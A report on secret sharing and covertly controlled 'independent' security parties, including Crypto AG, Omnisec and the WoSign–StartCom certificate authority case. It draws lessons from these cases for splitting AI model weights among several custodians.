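# Independent security parties that were secretly compromised: the historical cases and what they predict for custodians of AI model weights

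## Why security systems rely on separate parties, and what counts as a compromise

Many security systems divide a secret, or the power to use it, among several holders so that no one holder can misuse it alone. A company may require three executives to sign a large payment, and a cryptocurrency exchange may spread a signing key over machines in several countries. This protection lasts only while the holders are independent of each other, which outsiders can seldom check. The historical record offers evidence of how often supposedly separate holders have turned out to be controlled by one party.

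Each such holder is a trusted party, meaning a person, company or agency whose honest conduct a security system depends on. "Trusted" here refers only to that dependence. For example, someone who types a card number into a website depends on a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that uses signed certificates to vouch that a website is what it claims to be. Most people who depend on a CA could not name it. Some systems depend on a single trusted party, while others spread the dependence over several because the designer does not want to rely entirely on one.

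### Splitting a secret

The basic tool is secret sharing, which splits data into shares so that a set number of them can rebuild it and any smaller number reveals nothing. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) explains why this is useful for cryptographic keys. A key kept in one well-guarded place can be lost through a single computer failure or sudden death. Storing copies in several places protects against that loss but makes the key easier to steal. The paper lists three ways a copy could be compromised, all of which occur in the cases in this report: "computer penetration, betrayal, or human errors".

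A small example shows how splitting a secret can avoid both dangers of copying it. The secret is a digit, say 7, and only the last digit of any sum counts, so 8 + 5 gives 3. The owner picks two shares at random, 4 and 8, then chooses 5 as the third because 4 + 8 + 5 is 17, which ends in 7. Ann gets the 4, Ben the 8 and Carla the 5, and together they can rebuild the secret by adding their shares.

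Suppose Ann and Ben pool their shares, which add to 2, without telling Carla. If Carla's share is 0, the secret is 2; if it is 1, the secret is 3; and so on up to 9, which would make the secret 1. Every possible secret fits exactly one value of Carla's share, and all ten values are equally likely, so Ann and Ben's two shares contain no information about the secret, and a faster computer would not help them. The same is true of the other two pairs. *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev, 2019), a report for the US standards institute NIST, gives the same construction with strings of bits in place of digits.

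The threshold is the number of shares, keys or signatures needed to act or to rebuild the secret. In the example it is three out of three, so Carla can destroy the secret by losing her share. Shamir's scheme lets the owner set a lower threshold. For two out of three, the owner chooses a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the secret, and gives each holder a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two holders can work out the line from their points, but one holder alone learns nothing about the secret because a line can be drawn from a single point to any height on the axis. For example, the owner could hide the secret 7 with the line 7 + 3x, using arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by 11. The three holders then get the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 2 and 5. The first two holders subtract their values to find the slope (2 − 10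 = −8, which is 3 in this arithmetic), then subtract the slope from 10 to get 7.

For a general threshold *k*, Shamir replaced the line with a random polynomial,

q(x) = a₀ + a₁x + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹,

where a₀ is the secret and holder number *i* receives q(i). Any *k* points determine the polynomial. With *k* − 1 points, exactly one polynomial fits each candidate secret, and all of them are equally likely. With five holders and a threshold of three, an owner can lose two shares and a thief can steal two of the surviving three, and the owner still recovers the secret while the thief learns nothing.

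Shamir gave the example of a company whose cheques need three executives' cards. A dishonest executive then "must have at least two accomplices" to forge a cheque. How well this protects the company depends on how hard it is to find accomplices.

The owner can also renew the shares periodically by drawing a new polynomial with the same secret. Old shares do not combine with new ones, so a thief who steals one share a year cannot recover the secret if the shares are renewed between thefts. But Brandão and colleagues note that renewal restores the system only if no intrusion persists. An actor who secretly owns a holder, or has permanent access to its computers, receives the new share too. Covert control that lasts for years is therefore a worse threat than a one-time theft.

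### Using a secret without rebuilding it

Secret sharing protects data in storage, but the data ordinarily has to be reassembled on one machine to be used. Multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties compute on the data while it stays split, so none of them sees the whole.

Addition is easy. The owner splits a second secret, 6, into shares 1, 2 and 3, and gives these to Ann, Ben and Carla too. Each adds their two shares and keeps the last digit, so Ann gets 5, Ben gets 0 (from 10) and Carla gets 8. They publish these results, which add to 13. The last digit of that sum, 3, is also the last digit of 7 + 6, so they have added two numbers that none of them has seen. *A Probabilistic Separation Logic* (2019) works through a version in which three parties each contribute a private number and all learn only the total. Multiplication takes more work and more messages, which matters for AI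 models because running one consists largely of multiplications.

### The assumption underneath

Ann, Ben and Carla can agree to combine their shares and recover the secret. Every scheme of this sort therefore rests on a non-collusion assumption, which is that no single actor obtains a threshold of shares by agreement, theft or control. *Silent Guardians* (2026) calls this assumption inherent to two-server designs, since rebuilding the data takes both servers. A security proof shows that nothing leaks if one actor holds fewer than a threshold of the shares, but it cannot show that this condition is met. Gong, Kate and colleagues write in *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing* that once an attacker holds more than the threshold, "all bets are off".

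*Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (Dauterman, Fang and colleagues, 2022) observed that many academic papers "simply assume" servers that do not collude. *MORSE* (2024), which describes a scheme with two servers, argues that its servers have reason not to collude because they belong to rival cloud providers. If one provider hands over its share, the other gains proof of a data leak and can then invoke privacy law against its rival and take its customers. Gong and colleagues try to build a similar deterrent into the system. In their simpler mechanism, the first party to prove knowledge of the secret collects a reward and all the others pay a penalty, so conspirators have reason to betray each other. This works as long as every group able to rebuild the secret contains at least two self-interested parties.

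These are decent arguments against collusion between independent parties, but they barely apply to covert control, because both require two parties with separate interests. If one actor secretly owns both cloud providers, neither will sue the other, and if the same intruder has access to both, neither provider knows there is anything to report.

The number of holders is not enough to judge a system's security either. Brandão and colleagues point out that a threshold figure doesn't measure how hard the holders are to compromise. If they all run the same operating system, one flaw in it may let an attacker compromise all of them with about as much effort as the first. One entity may also pose as several holders. Dauterman and colleagues describe a developer who puts each share with a different cloud company but keeps the administrator's login to all of them, so anyone who steals that login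 can get every share. The cryptocurrency custody companies in their survey split signing keys across several secure hardware modules, but in each case a single company installed and maintained all the modules, and customers could not check the arrangement.

The same survey did find real separation in the system that collects usage statistics from the Firefox browser. One server belongs to Firefox and the other to the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt, a free certificate service. But separation is laborious. The non-profit had to debug and test across organisations with no common release process, and Meta reported that a two-party system for measuring advertising at first took months to set up with each new advertiser. This extra work and delay give every operator a reason to let one firm run the whole system.

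Standards bodies mostly leave it to whoever deploys a system to justify the assumption that its parties will not collude. NIST's current call for threshold schemes, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), requires a security analysis of each scheme's logical specification, while comments on the security of a deployment are only "welcome". This division of labour is sensible for cryptographers, but it means that evidence for the non-collusion assumption has to come from outside cryptography. The past behaviour of supposedly independent parties is one of the few sources.

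### Why anyone would split an AI model

Weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The developer's spending on data, engineers and computing produces that one file, which a thief can use at what *CloakLM* (2026) calls negligible marginal cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a closed model in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and says that no confirmed public case of weight theft was known as of December 2025. Many safeguards are also built into the weights, so a thief could remove them and pass on an unrestricted copy, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns. Inside a developer, many people have access to the weights, according to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The proposed response to these risks is to divide the weights among several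 weight custodians, organisations that each hold a model's weights, or a share of them, for the developer. A thief would then have to steal from several organisations, and no single organisation could run the model alone. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) wanted an arrangement in which each party must consent to every use of the model, both during and after training.

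Some proposals divide the model itself instead of using secret sharing. Martic and colleagues judged MPC too slow for training large networks (they put its overhead in 2018 at more than 24-fold for each multiplication) and suggested giving each party different layers of the model. Each party then holds real weights rather than random-looking numbers, so security depends on how much retraining it would take to replace the missing layers. They tested this by wiping one layer of a trained network and measuring the retraining needed to recover, as a fraction of the original training. The type and position of the missing layer mattered more than its size, and their figures are upper bounds, since a cleverer attacker might need less retraining. Shrestha, Ravichandran and Kim (2024), in *Secure Multiparty Generative AI*, spread the middle layers of a small language model over two sets of outside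 servers. Its output fell from about 40 tokens (word fragments) a second to about one, and protecting the weights still required at least one honest server. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed layer splitting, MPC and secure hardware as ideas in need of working demonstrations. Better engineering may reduce the slowness, but it would not remove the dependence on separate custodians.

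### What counts as a compromise

Plenty of security failures have nothing to do with false independence. An episode is relevant to the custodians' problem if it meets three conditions:

- (a) Users relied on the party as independent. A subsidiary that trades under its parent's name does not qualify.
- (b) Another actor controlled it covertly. Carelessness alone is not enough, and neither is an open court order.
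- (c) The actor subverted either one party or several jointly, and the evidence shows which.

The last condition matters most for what a case can prove. In a joint compromise, one actor controls enough supposedly separate parties to defeat the system. Some systems can be defeated without one. Browsers accept certificates from many authorities, and The ISP Column (2020) describes the whole arrangement as "only as trustable as the worst performing" of them. An attacker who wants to impersonate a website needs to compromise only one authority. If a model were split among five custodians with a threshold of three, the attacker would have to compromise three of them separately or find a common cause, meaning one event or condition that compromises several parties together.

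Some of the most famous cases are compromises of a single party, such as Crypto AG, a Swiss cipher-machine maker secretly owned by American and West German intelligence. These cases are good evidence that someone else can control a respected and supposedly independent party for a long time. They are weaker evidence about how likely several parties are to be compromised together, which depends on how closely their failures are linked. Fewer cases involve one actor controlling several parties at once, but those deserve more weight.

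Covert control has come about by five routes:

- Ownership: an actor buys or founds the party and hides the fact.
- Break-in: an intruder enters the party's computers and uses its authority.
- Altered code: someone changes the software or hardware that the party makes or runs.
- A common operator or tool: one firm, administrator or program stands behind parties that look separate.
- Recruited insiders: an outside service wins over people who work for the party.

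Some of these routes extend from one party to several more easily than others. A spy service has to recruit someone in each institution, and an owner has to buy each company. Altered code reaches every party that installs the same product. If several parties share an operator, an attacker who controls the operator controls all of them.

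## Secret ownership of the supplier: Crypto AG and Omnisec

An actor who secretly owns a supplier doesn't need to break into it, because the owner appoints the managers, approves the products and can decide which customers get the weak ones. The best-documented example is Crypto AG, a company near Zug in Switzerland. It sold cipher machines, which scramble messages so that only someone with the right key can read them, to more than 120 countries. Few of the ministries and armies that bought the machines could judge the design themselves, so they relied on the maker, and Swiss neutrality worked in Crypto AG's favor. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the West German foreign intelligence service (BND) secretly owned the company together from 1970, and the CIA owned it alone from 1994.

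Most of the detail comes from two internal documents, a 96-page history that the CIA completed in 2004 and an oral history that German intelligence officials compiled in 2008. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), published in the Washington Post, describes both. The fullest technical account is *Operation RUBICON*, written by the founders of Crypto Museum, a Dutch collection of cipher machines, who also advised the reporters. The two accounts differ on several dates and sums. "Rubicon" was the operation's later code name, and "Minerva" was the company's.

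### From a handshake to a purchase

The founder, Boris Hagelin, was a Swedish engineer who became rich in the Second World War, when an American typewriter factory built about 140,000 of his M-209 machines for the US Army. After the war most countries used Hagelin equipment, and American codebreakers could read the messages it encrypted. His new model, the CX-52, threatened to end that because its wheels moved irregularly, which defeated the existing methods. William Friedman, the leading American cryptologist and a friend of Hagelin's since the 1930s, proposed a deal. In Miller's account, the two men shook hands on it over dinner in Washington in 1951. Hagelin would sell his best machines only to countries that the United States approved, and sell older, weaker models to the rest. The United States would pay him up to $700,000 for lost sales.

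Crypto Museum reports that the US committee in charge turned down Friedman's proposal in 1950 and again in 1951 because its members did not trust Hagelin. Hagelin acted as if he had a deal anyway. He passed on customer details and, in 1952, sent Friedman a nearly finished CX-52 to examine. But in 1957, with unsold stock piling up, he secretly sold 347 CX machines to countries on the forbidden list. The CIA put the terms in writing in 1960 and paid him for his cooperation. Miller puts the lump sum at $855,000 and Crypto Museum puts it at $600,000, and both report further payments of at least $70,000 a year.

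Until the mid-1960s, the arrangement only kept strong machines away from certain countries. It expanded when electronic circuits began to replace wheels. Crypto AG's engineers had almost no experience with electronics, so the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking service, designed the inner workings of the new machines. The company could now sell a modern machine to any country, and the NSA could read messages encrypted on the machines it had weakened.

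By the late 1960s Hagelin was in his seventies and looking for a buyer. French intelligence offered in 1967 to buy Crypto AG together with the Germans, and Hagelin reported the offer to the CIA. The Americans argued among themselves for two years. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND agreed to buy it in equal shares and exclude the French. Miller puts the price at about $5.75 million, while Crypto Museum gives 25 million Swiss francs and converts this to about $7 million. These are probably the same price, since the exchange rate of the time, a little over four francs to the dollar, makes the Swiss figure about $5.8 million.

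The partnership lasted 23 years. German officials had long disliked selling weak machines to allies such as Italy and Spain. By the early 1990s the company had also stopped making a profit, and after Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman in 1992 the Germans feared exposure. The CIA bought their half for about $17 million, and the shares changed hands on 30 June 1994. In 2018 new owners bought most of the company's assets. The CIA history covers events only up to the mid-1990s, so the claim that the agency stayed until 2018 rests on Miller's interviews with current and former officials.

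### How the owners stayed hidden

The buyers used bearer shares, which belong to whoever physically holds them, so the owners' names did not have to appear in any register. They also bought the company through intermediaries. According to Crypto Museum's reconstruction, a Liechtenstein law firm ran the holding company and believed that the buyer was a Munich trust company. The trust company believed that it was acting for the German federal property administration. That office was a cover for the BND, which then passed half the shares to the CIA in a private memorandum, so even the trust company did not know that the Americans were involved. The law firm may have guessed more, since according to Miller, the BND history describes its fee as mainly a payment for silence.

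The German electronics group Siemens, which already advised Crypto AG on new products, provided further cover by agreeing to pose as its owner if anyone asked too many questions.

This arrangement survived a police investigation. After the 2020 press reports, the GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary delegation that oversees the country's intelligence services, reviewed the old files. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) records that the federal police questioned 21 current and former employees, directors and advisers in 1994. The police traced the ownership only as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with West German capital, and in May 1995 they closed their inquiry without establishing who owned the company.

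Very few people inside Crypto AG knew about the CIA. According to Miller, the manager Sture Nyberg was the only member of the new board who knew when it took over in 1970. Later chief executives also knew. The company had more than 250 employees by the mid-1970s, and managers led the engineers to believe that the odd algorithms they had to build came from Siemens.

Some of Crypto AG's engineers were hard to deceive. Peter Frutiger, the head of research and development, fixed the weakness in the Syrian army's machines, and the NSA could no longer read Syrian messages. The chief executive fired him in 1977, though Frutiger said in 2020 that he had known about the operation all along and had left for reasons of conscience. The company then hired Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer whom NSA officials judged "too bright to remain unwitting". She designed an algorithm that the NSA could not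 break, and it went into 50 machines before managers noticed. They sold those machines to banks and put the weak algorithm back into the rest.

The owners concluded that they needed an insider with enough standing to end such arguments. In 1979, on the recommendation of Swedish intelligence, they recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor. Every six weeks he left Zug to meet NSA and German codebreakers, agreed on changes with them and brought the designs back for the engineers to build. He stayed for about 15 years. A handful of insiders, led by the chief executive and Widman, therefore controlled what hundreds of employees produced.

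### Making a machine breakable

The electronic machines produced a long stream of bits (ones and zeros) from the key. In a typical design, the sender's machine added this stream to the message bit by bit, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. The receiver's machine had the same key and produced the same stream. Adding the stream a second time cancelled it and left the message. The message stayed secret only if outsiders could not predict the stream.

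The usual component for making the stream was the shift register, a row of cells that each hold one bit. At every step the machine outputs the leftmost bit, moves the others one place to the left and fills the empty cell with the sum of certain chosen cells. Take a tiny register that starts with 1, 0, 0, 0. If the machine adds the first and second cells, the output is

100010011010111

and then it repeats. Fifteen bits is the longest cycle that four cells can give with a rule of this kind. If the machine adds the first and third cells instead, the output is 100010, followed by the same six bits again. The two machines look identical from the outside and contain the same parts.

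Repetition is dangerous because two pieces of text may be encrypted with the same stretch of the stream. An eavesdropper who adds the two encrypted texts together cancels the stream, leaving the sum of two ordinary texts, which a codebreaker can separate by guessing likely words. Peter Jenks, an NSA analyst, realised that a clever designer could build a circuit whose output seemed random and endless but repeated soon enough for the NSA's computers to exploit. A customer who tested only short samples would notice a cycle of six bits but could miss one of many millions.

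A long cycle does not make a stream safe either. The 15-bit output above contains eight ones and seven zeros, so it would pass a simple test for balance. But someone who knows which cells the machine adds needs only four consecutive bits to calculate the rest. A stream can therefore look irregular in statistical tests even when someone knows a shortcut for predicting it. Real machines combined several registers in more complicated ways. Miller and Crypto Museum explain the principle used to weaken them but do not print the rigged circuits.

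Jenks first tried the approach on the mechanical CX-52. Under some settings the machine had a short cycle, which made it easy to break. His version, the CX-52M, had a much longer cycle, but its wheels moved in a pattern he could predict. Crypto AG advertised it as the more secure model, and customers ordered many of them. The first electronic machine with NSA logic was the H-460. Miller dates its release to 1967, while Crypto Museum says the company announced it in 1970 and had to relaunch it two years later because of technical faults.

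By around 1980 the procedure had settled into a routine:

1. Mathematicians at the NSA or the German cipher office wrote an algorithm. The partners' rules required it to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and, if someone did find the flaw, "easily masked as implementation or human errors".
2. A plausible intermediary brought it to the company. At different times this was Siemens, the American electronics firm Motorola, a CIA front company called Intercom Associates, or Widman.
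3. Crypto AG built an "unreadable" version, which the agencies could not break, and a "readable" one, which they could. The owners decided which country got which. NATO members, Sweden and Switzerland were at first all entitled to the unreadable version, but the NSA kept striking allies off the list, among them Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey.
4. The customer tested the machine, chose its own secret keys and began sending messages.
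5. The agencies intercepted those messages from the air or from cables, which was still hard work, and used their knowledge of the algorithm to break them. Miller reports that this sometimes took seconds where an honest machine would have taken months.
6. If a customer complained, the company supplied a better algorithm that the agencies could also break.

Most models did not leak the key, but a customer's messages could be read even if it guarded its keys perfectly. Crypto Museum names one exception, the CSE-280 voice encryptor, which hid the key in the signal at the start of each transmission.

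The best-known weakness is in the HC-500 series of machines. Jenks had designed the algorithm to last at least 20 years. In February 1979, about two years after the launch, Jürg Spörndli, a Crypto AG engineer who did not know the secret, found that he could break it if he knew 100 characters of the original message. The company had already sold more than 1,700 of the machines. Another NSA mathematician wrote a replacement that stopped this attack. Installing it in the portable HC-520 meant soldering in three new memory chips. In June the Argentine navy found the same weakness and summoned the chief executive to Buenos Aires. It accepted the replacement, but it mainly wanted to read its neighbours' messages, so it asked the company not to warn them. In 1981 Widman installed another algorithm, which resisted more advanced attacks of the same type but which the agencies could exploit as well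 as before.

Customers did find flaws. Italy, Egypt, Austria and Yugoslavia all complained about weak algorithms at some point, but they could not tell a planted flaw from a mistake, and a supplier that apologises and repairs the fault looks honest. The Swiss authorities had the same difficulty, even with better information. In 1977 the company's former head of development told the federal police that German and American intelligence owned the firm and had it build in weaknesses. According to GPDel, the army's signals office then suggested obtaining a suspect machine from abroad, which took until 1982. A year later its specialists reported that they had found a mismatch between the circuit and the user manual but could neither prove the accusation nor rule it out. The investigation went no further.

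### What the owners gained

The documents name at least 62 of the customer countries, according to Miller. In some years, including in the 1980s, roughly 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto AG machines.

Crypto Museum's account indicates how much ownership added. Around 1980, the NSA could read 96 percent of the messages it intercepted from Crypto AG's electronic machines, but only about 7 percent of those from the new machines of Gretag, a Swiss competitor that the agencies did not control. These figures come from the people who ran the operation, who had reason to exaggerate its success, but the gap is so wide that moderate exaggeration would not matter much.

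Iran was among the most valuable targets. During the hostage crisis that began in 1979, American negotiators communicated with Tehran through Algeria, and Iran and Algeria both used Crypto AG machines. Bobby Ray Inman, who directed the NSA at the time, told Miller that the agency could answer about 85 percent of President Carter's questions about Iranian reactions. The NSA also read the Egyptian president's messages home during the 1978 peace talks at Camp David. According to the CIA history, Washington passed intelligence from Argentina's Crypto AG machines to Britain during the Falklands War of 1982, but Crypto Museum says that the NSA refused to help and that the Dutch navy showed the British how to break the machines.

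The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG because they suspected its Western ties. The operation therefore worked worst against the states with the most expertise and the most reason for caution, though the agencies still learned about both from other countries' reports of dealings with them. Suspicion alone did not protect Iran, which doubted its machines for years but went back to buying them almost as soon as it had released the salesman.

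### What Swiss intelligence knew

GPDel reported that from autumn 1993 Switzerland's own foreign intelligence service had reliable information that American and German intelligence owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak machines. The service did not warn the customers. It collected technical details of the weak machines so that it could break their encryption itself, and after 2001 it did so with American consent. GPDel concluded that this amounted to cooperation between the Swiss and American services, and that the Swiss authorities therefore share responsibility for what the company did.

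The head of the service and one or two colleagues kept the knowledge to themselves. In 1994, when the federal police were trying to identify the company's owners, the service told them it had no sign that foreign intelligence was behind the company. A briefing for the defence minister that March also left out what the head of the service knew. In 2017 the director of the successor service refused even to accept a written note on the subject. No defence minister learned about it until August 2019.

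This is a problem for reward schemes against collusion like the one Gong and colleagues proposed, because Swiss intelligence gained more by keeping quiet and sharing the access. The other governments involved did not tell the buyers either. Miller lists Switzerland, Israel, Sweden and the United Kingdom as countries that knew about the operation or received intelligence from it. Electrospaces' *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), a partial English translation with commentary, adds that five European services had worked together on codebreaking since 1976 and exchanged details of the weakened algorithms.

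The Swiss files are also separate evidence for a story that otherwise depends on leaked papers. Some readers doubted that the CIA history was real. Intel Today's blog post *CRYPTO AG — “MINERVA A History”* (2020) listed the reasons: hardly anyone had seen the document, its title was awkward English, it confused "ensure" with "insure", and a person who claimed to have read it compared the style to a cheap novel. The post suggested that the agencies had leaked a flattering version of events before the Swiss investigators could publish a worse one.

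GPDel obtained its own copy of the history from Swiss intelligence and found that the accompanying information left no doubt about its authenticity. It also found that passages on Switzerland were often vague and sometimes wrong, which it attributed to American authors who knew little about the country. Crypto Museum found that the history wrongly gives 1979 as the year Jenks died of cancer, when he had only left the NSA and lived another ten years. Letters between Friedman and Hagelin also document the early period, and the NSA itself released them in censored form in 2015 (Kornbluh, 2020, *The CIA rigged foreign spy devices for years*).

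The secret ownership and the weak machines are well established, because Swiss intelligence learned of both at the time from its own sources. The percentages and the more striking anecdotes have less support. Kornbluh urged the CIA to declassify the whole history, but as of late 2020 the public had seen only excerpts.

### Omnisec: from one vendor to two

For a cautious ministry that had heard the rumours about Crypto AG, Omnisec would have been an obvious Swiss alternative. It began in 1987, when Gretag's parent company, the chemicals group Ciba-Geigy, grew uncomfortable with the secretive business of selling cipher machines to governments and split it off. According to Crypto Museum's *Omnisec*, the new firm took over Gretag's government customers and some of its patents, and became one of Crypto AG's main competitors.

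GPDel's report gave the first official indication that a Swiss manufacturer other than Crypto AG had sold insecure machines to the federal government, including its intelligence services, and to two large companies. The defence ministry had learned of the sales at some point between 2002 and 2008. GPDel did not name the manufacturer or say who was responsible for making the machines insecure. On 25 November 2020, about two weeks after the report came out, the Swiss broadcaster SRF identified the firm as Omnisec and linked it to American intelligence. According to Swissinfo's summary of the broadcast, *Second Swiss firm allegedly sold encrypted spying devices*, the suspect machines were the OC-500 series, and the buyers included several federal agencies and UBS, the country's largest bank. The Swiss authorities noticed the weakness only in the mid-2000s.

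One of SRF's sources, Ueli Maurer, a cryptography professor in Zurich who advised Omnisec for years, said on the record that the NSA had approached the company through him in 1989. He says that he turned the agency down. According to Crypto Museum, he had earlier denied that the NSA made the approach. His account is good evidence that the NSA wanted influence over Omnisec, but not that it got any.

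The claims about who controlled Omnisec are less clear. Swissinfo refers to "ties" to US intelligence. Crypto Museum says in one place that the CIA and NSA controlled the company and in another that the CIA owned it. It also credits GPDel with finding that the second firm sold rigged machines under CIA control, which is more than GPDel wrote. Former intelligence officials told Miller that after the BND left, the CIA secretly bought a second encryption company and propped up a third, but the documents gave no details of either. If Omnisec was that second company, the CIA bought it no earlier than the end of 1993, but Crypto Museum says the CIA owned it by 1991.

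Omnisec had always claimed that no intelligence service influenced it. Its last head, Clemens Kammer, answered SRF with a general statement about how much its customers valued security and discretion. UBS said it had no indication that anyone had exposed sensitive data. The Swiss journalist Daniel Stern had investigated Omnisec's finances for years without finding proof.

A second Swiss vendor almost certainly sold insecure machines, and SRF's identification of that vendor as Omnisec is plausible. American involvement is likely, given the 1989 approach and the CIA's activities at Crypto AG, but secret ownership of Omnisec remains an allegation. If true, it is a clear example of how one actor can come to control two competitors. Many of Omnisec's first customers had bought from Gretag, which had resisted the agencies, and the sale of the business moved them to Omnisec without their choosing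 it.

Even then, it would not quite be a joint compromise in the sense that matters for weight custodians, because a government normally sent a message through one machine, and control of that machine's maker was enough to expose it. If a government had encrypted each message twice, first on a Crypto AG machine and then on an Omnisec one, one honest maker would have kept the message secret. None of these accounts describes a customer who did this.

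### Gretag and the Dutch and German makers

Gretag's case shows that a supplier could refuse to be bought. The NSA and CIA tried repeatedly to buy the company from the 1970s on, but its owner, Ciba-Geigy, would not sell. A BND officer quoted by Crypto Museum called Gretag the biggest danger to the operation, and Crypto AG's owners responded with price cuts and smear campaigns. What remained of Gretag's cipher business went to AT&T in 1991, with encouragement from the CIA, and then to a firm founded by two former NSA employees. The business closed in 2004.

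In the 1980s Turkey wanted to use the Aroflex, a secure machine that the Dutch company Philips made for NATO, for its diplomatic messages. According to Crypto Museum, the NSA, Dutch intelligence and Philips arranged for Turkey to get a version that looked like a real Aroflex but contained the modified insides of a weaker civilian model, so the Western services could go on reading Turkish messages. Siemens had refused to make such a machine.

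The BND compromised TST Timmann, a small firm near Munich, without buying it. Its owner agreed to cooperate in return for export licences and technical help. The BND also placed one of its own engineers in the company, where he wrote the algorithms for several years.

Crypto Museum lists more than a dozen manufacturers as under the influence of Western intelligence, including Philips, Siemens, Nixdorf and Rohde & Schwarz, and only two, Gretag and the Australian firm RanData, as free of it. The list relies on unpublished documents and former BND officers, and "under control" covers anything from a planted engineer to a favour over an export licence. A fact sheet that GPDel received in 2007 gives some independent support for the general picture. It stated that many manufacturers built weaknesses into machines for certain customers, and that the United States and some of its allies were behind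 this.

If even half of that list is right, the market had far fewer independent suppliers than brands. Egypt's experience may be an example. After years of complaints about its Crypto AG machines, it decided to buy from Mils Electronic, a company in neutral Austria. Crypto Museum reports that the BND controlled Mils by then, with its ownership hidden behind a Liechtenstein law firm. How much this harmed Egypt is unclear, because most Mils machines used one-time tape, which nobody can break if the operators follow the rules.

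## Hidden common ownership: WoSign, StartCom and TrustCor

Buyers of cipher machines had almost no way to find out who owned the maker. A hidden owner of a certificate authority (CA) is easier to expose, because anyone can inspect the certificates a CA issues, accountants audit it, and browser makers question it on public mailing lists. In 2016 investigators proved that WoSign, a Chinese CA, had bought StartCom, an Israeli one, while the head of WoSign was still denying it.

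### Why a second certificate authority matters

A certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. When someone opens a bank's page, the browser checks that a certificate authority (CA) it trusts has signed the bank's certificate, then uses the key to set up an encrypted connection. The browser or operating system comes with a list of trusted CAs, which its maker selects through a process called a root program. To stay on the list, a CA has to pass regular audits and follow the minimum rules of the CA/Browser Forum, a body in which CAs and browser makers vote.

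Browsers do not normally limit a CA to particular sites. A Chinese CA can vouch for an American bank, and an intruder at the Dutch CA DigiNotar used its authority in 2011 to impersonate Gmail. Each new CA on the list therefore gives an attacker another way to impersonate websites.

Buying StartCom made WoSign harder to supervise, but no more able to impersonate websites, since its own signing key was already enough for that. A root program's main sanction is to stop trusting a CA, and an owner with a second CA can keep operating under the other name. The owner also gets an extra vote on the rules. After the purchase, WoSign and StartCom both voted on seven Forum ballots, although the Forum allows affiliated companies only one vote between them. Neither company's vote decided the result of any ballot.

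### The purchase of StartCom

The public inquiry began over a different fault, a bug in WoSign's free certificate service. An applicant who proved control of one domain could add any other domain to the certificate. In June 2015, an applicant used the bug to get a certificate for GitHub, the code-hosting site. GitHub complained to Google on 17 August 2016, according to *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (Whalley, 2016). A week later, Gervase Markham, who led Mozilla's investigation, opened the discussion with *Incidents involving the CA WoSign*.

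Browser makers had already heard reports about StartCom's ownership. Markham (2016), in *WoSign’s Ownership of StartCom*, reconstructed the purchase from company registers in three jurisdictions:

1. On 5 August 2015 someone set up a company called StartCom CA Ltd in Hong Kong. Its only shareholder was WoSign.
2. On 21 August a second StartCom CA Ltd appeared in Britain. The British register listed its owner as "StartCom CA Ltd", which looked as if the company owned itself but meant the one in Hong Kong.
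3. Around 1 November the 15 shareholders of the original Israeli company transferred all their shares to the British one.

Richard Wang, WoSign's chief executive, was the sole director of the Israeli and Hong Kong companies and one of two directors of the British one. The Chinese internet security company Qihoo 360 ultimately controlled both WoSign and StartCom.

None of this was illegal, and anyone could have looked up the records for a small fee. But Mozilla required CAs to report a change of ownership control, and WoSign and StartCom had not done so. When Mozilla asked in February 2016, Wang wrote that StartCom's legal ownership had not changed and that the British company was "one of the shareholder". StartCom's founder, Eddy Nigg, described WoSign as a long-standing business partner. On 2 September Wang still called the two companies independent. A week later, when Markham published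 the chain of ownership, Wang answered that the transaction was not finished. WoSign then announced "an equity investment" in StartCom, according to Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues*. A Hebrew-speaking lawyer checked the Israeli documents for Mozilla and confirmed that WoSign had owned all of StartCom since 1 November 2015.

Mozilla was therefore asking about common ownership within four months of the purchase, and it published the proof after ten months. Meanwhile, StartCom had sent legal threats to a former employee who tried to draw attention to the same facts.

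### Traces of a shared system

Investigators examined the certificates for evidence that one company ran the other, which common ownership alone does not prove. Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom* sets out that evidence.

Every certificate has a serial number. WoSign's had 32 digits in base 16 (where each digit has a value from 0 to 15), and in recent certificates the first digit was always between 1 and 6. If software chose that digit at random from 1 to 15, the chance of ten certificates in a row starting with 1 to 6 would be (6/15)¹⁰, or about one in 9,500. Mozilla never found the reason for the pattern, and the code WoSign offered as an explanation did not reproduce it. The pattern could still help identify WoSign's certificates, because another company was unlikely to share it by accident.

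StartCom had used shorter serial numbers. On 18 December 2015 it closed its website for an upgrade, and when it reopened four days later its new certificates had 32-digit serial numbers with the same odd first digit. Its quiet days also moved from Friday and Saturday, the Israeli weekend, to Saturday and Sunday. During the closure StartCom had issued three certificates in WoSign's name for Richard Wang's personal blog, apparently as tests.

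Mozilla concluded that StartCom was using WoSign's system or a copy of it. WoSign insisted that the two shared only the servers that tell browsers which certificates are no longer valid, but WoSign's own incident report makes this hard to believe. In June 2016, the security firm Computest changed one parameter in a request to StartCom's automatic service and received two WoSign certificates. WoSign (2016) explained that both companies used the same script and set a different parameter to reach each CA.

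### The backdated certificates

Computest's two certificates also had a start date six months in the past. To sign a certificate, a CA first condenses it into a short summary with a hash function. An old hash function, SHA-1, was no longer secure, so the Forum banned new SHA-1 certificates from 1 January 2016. Browsers enforced the ban by rejecting any SHA-1 certificate with a start date on or after that day. But the CA writes the start date itself, so it could sign a SHA-1 certificate in March 2016 and date it December 2015, and browsers would accept it.

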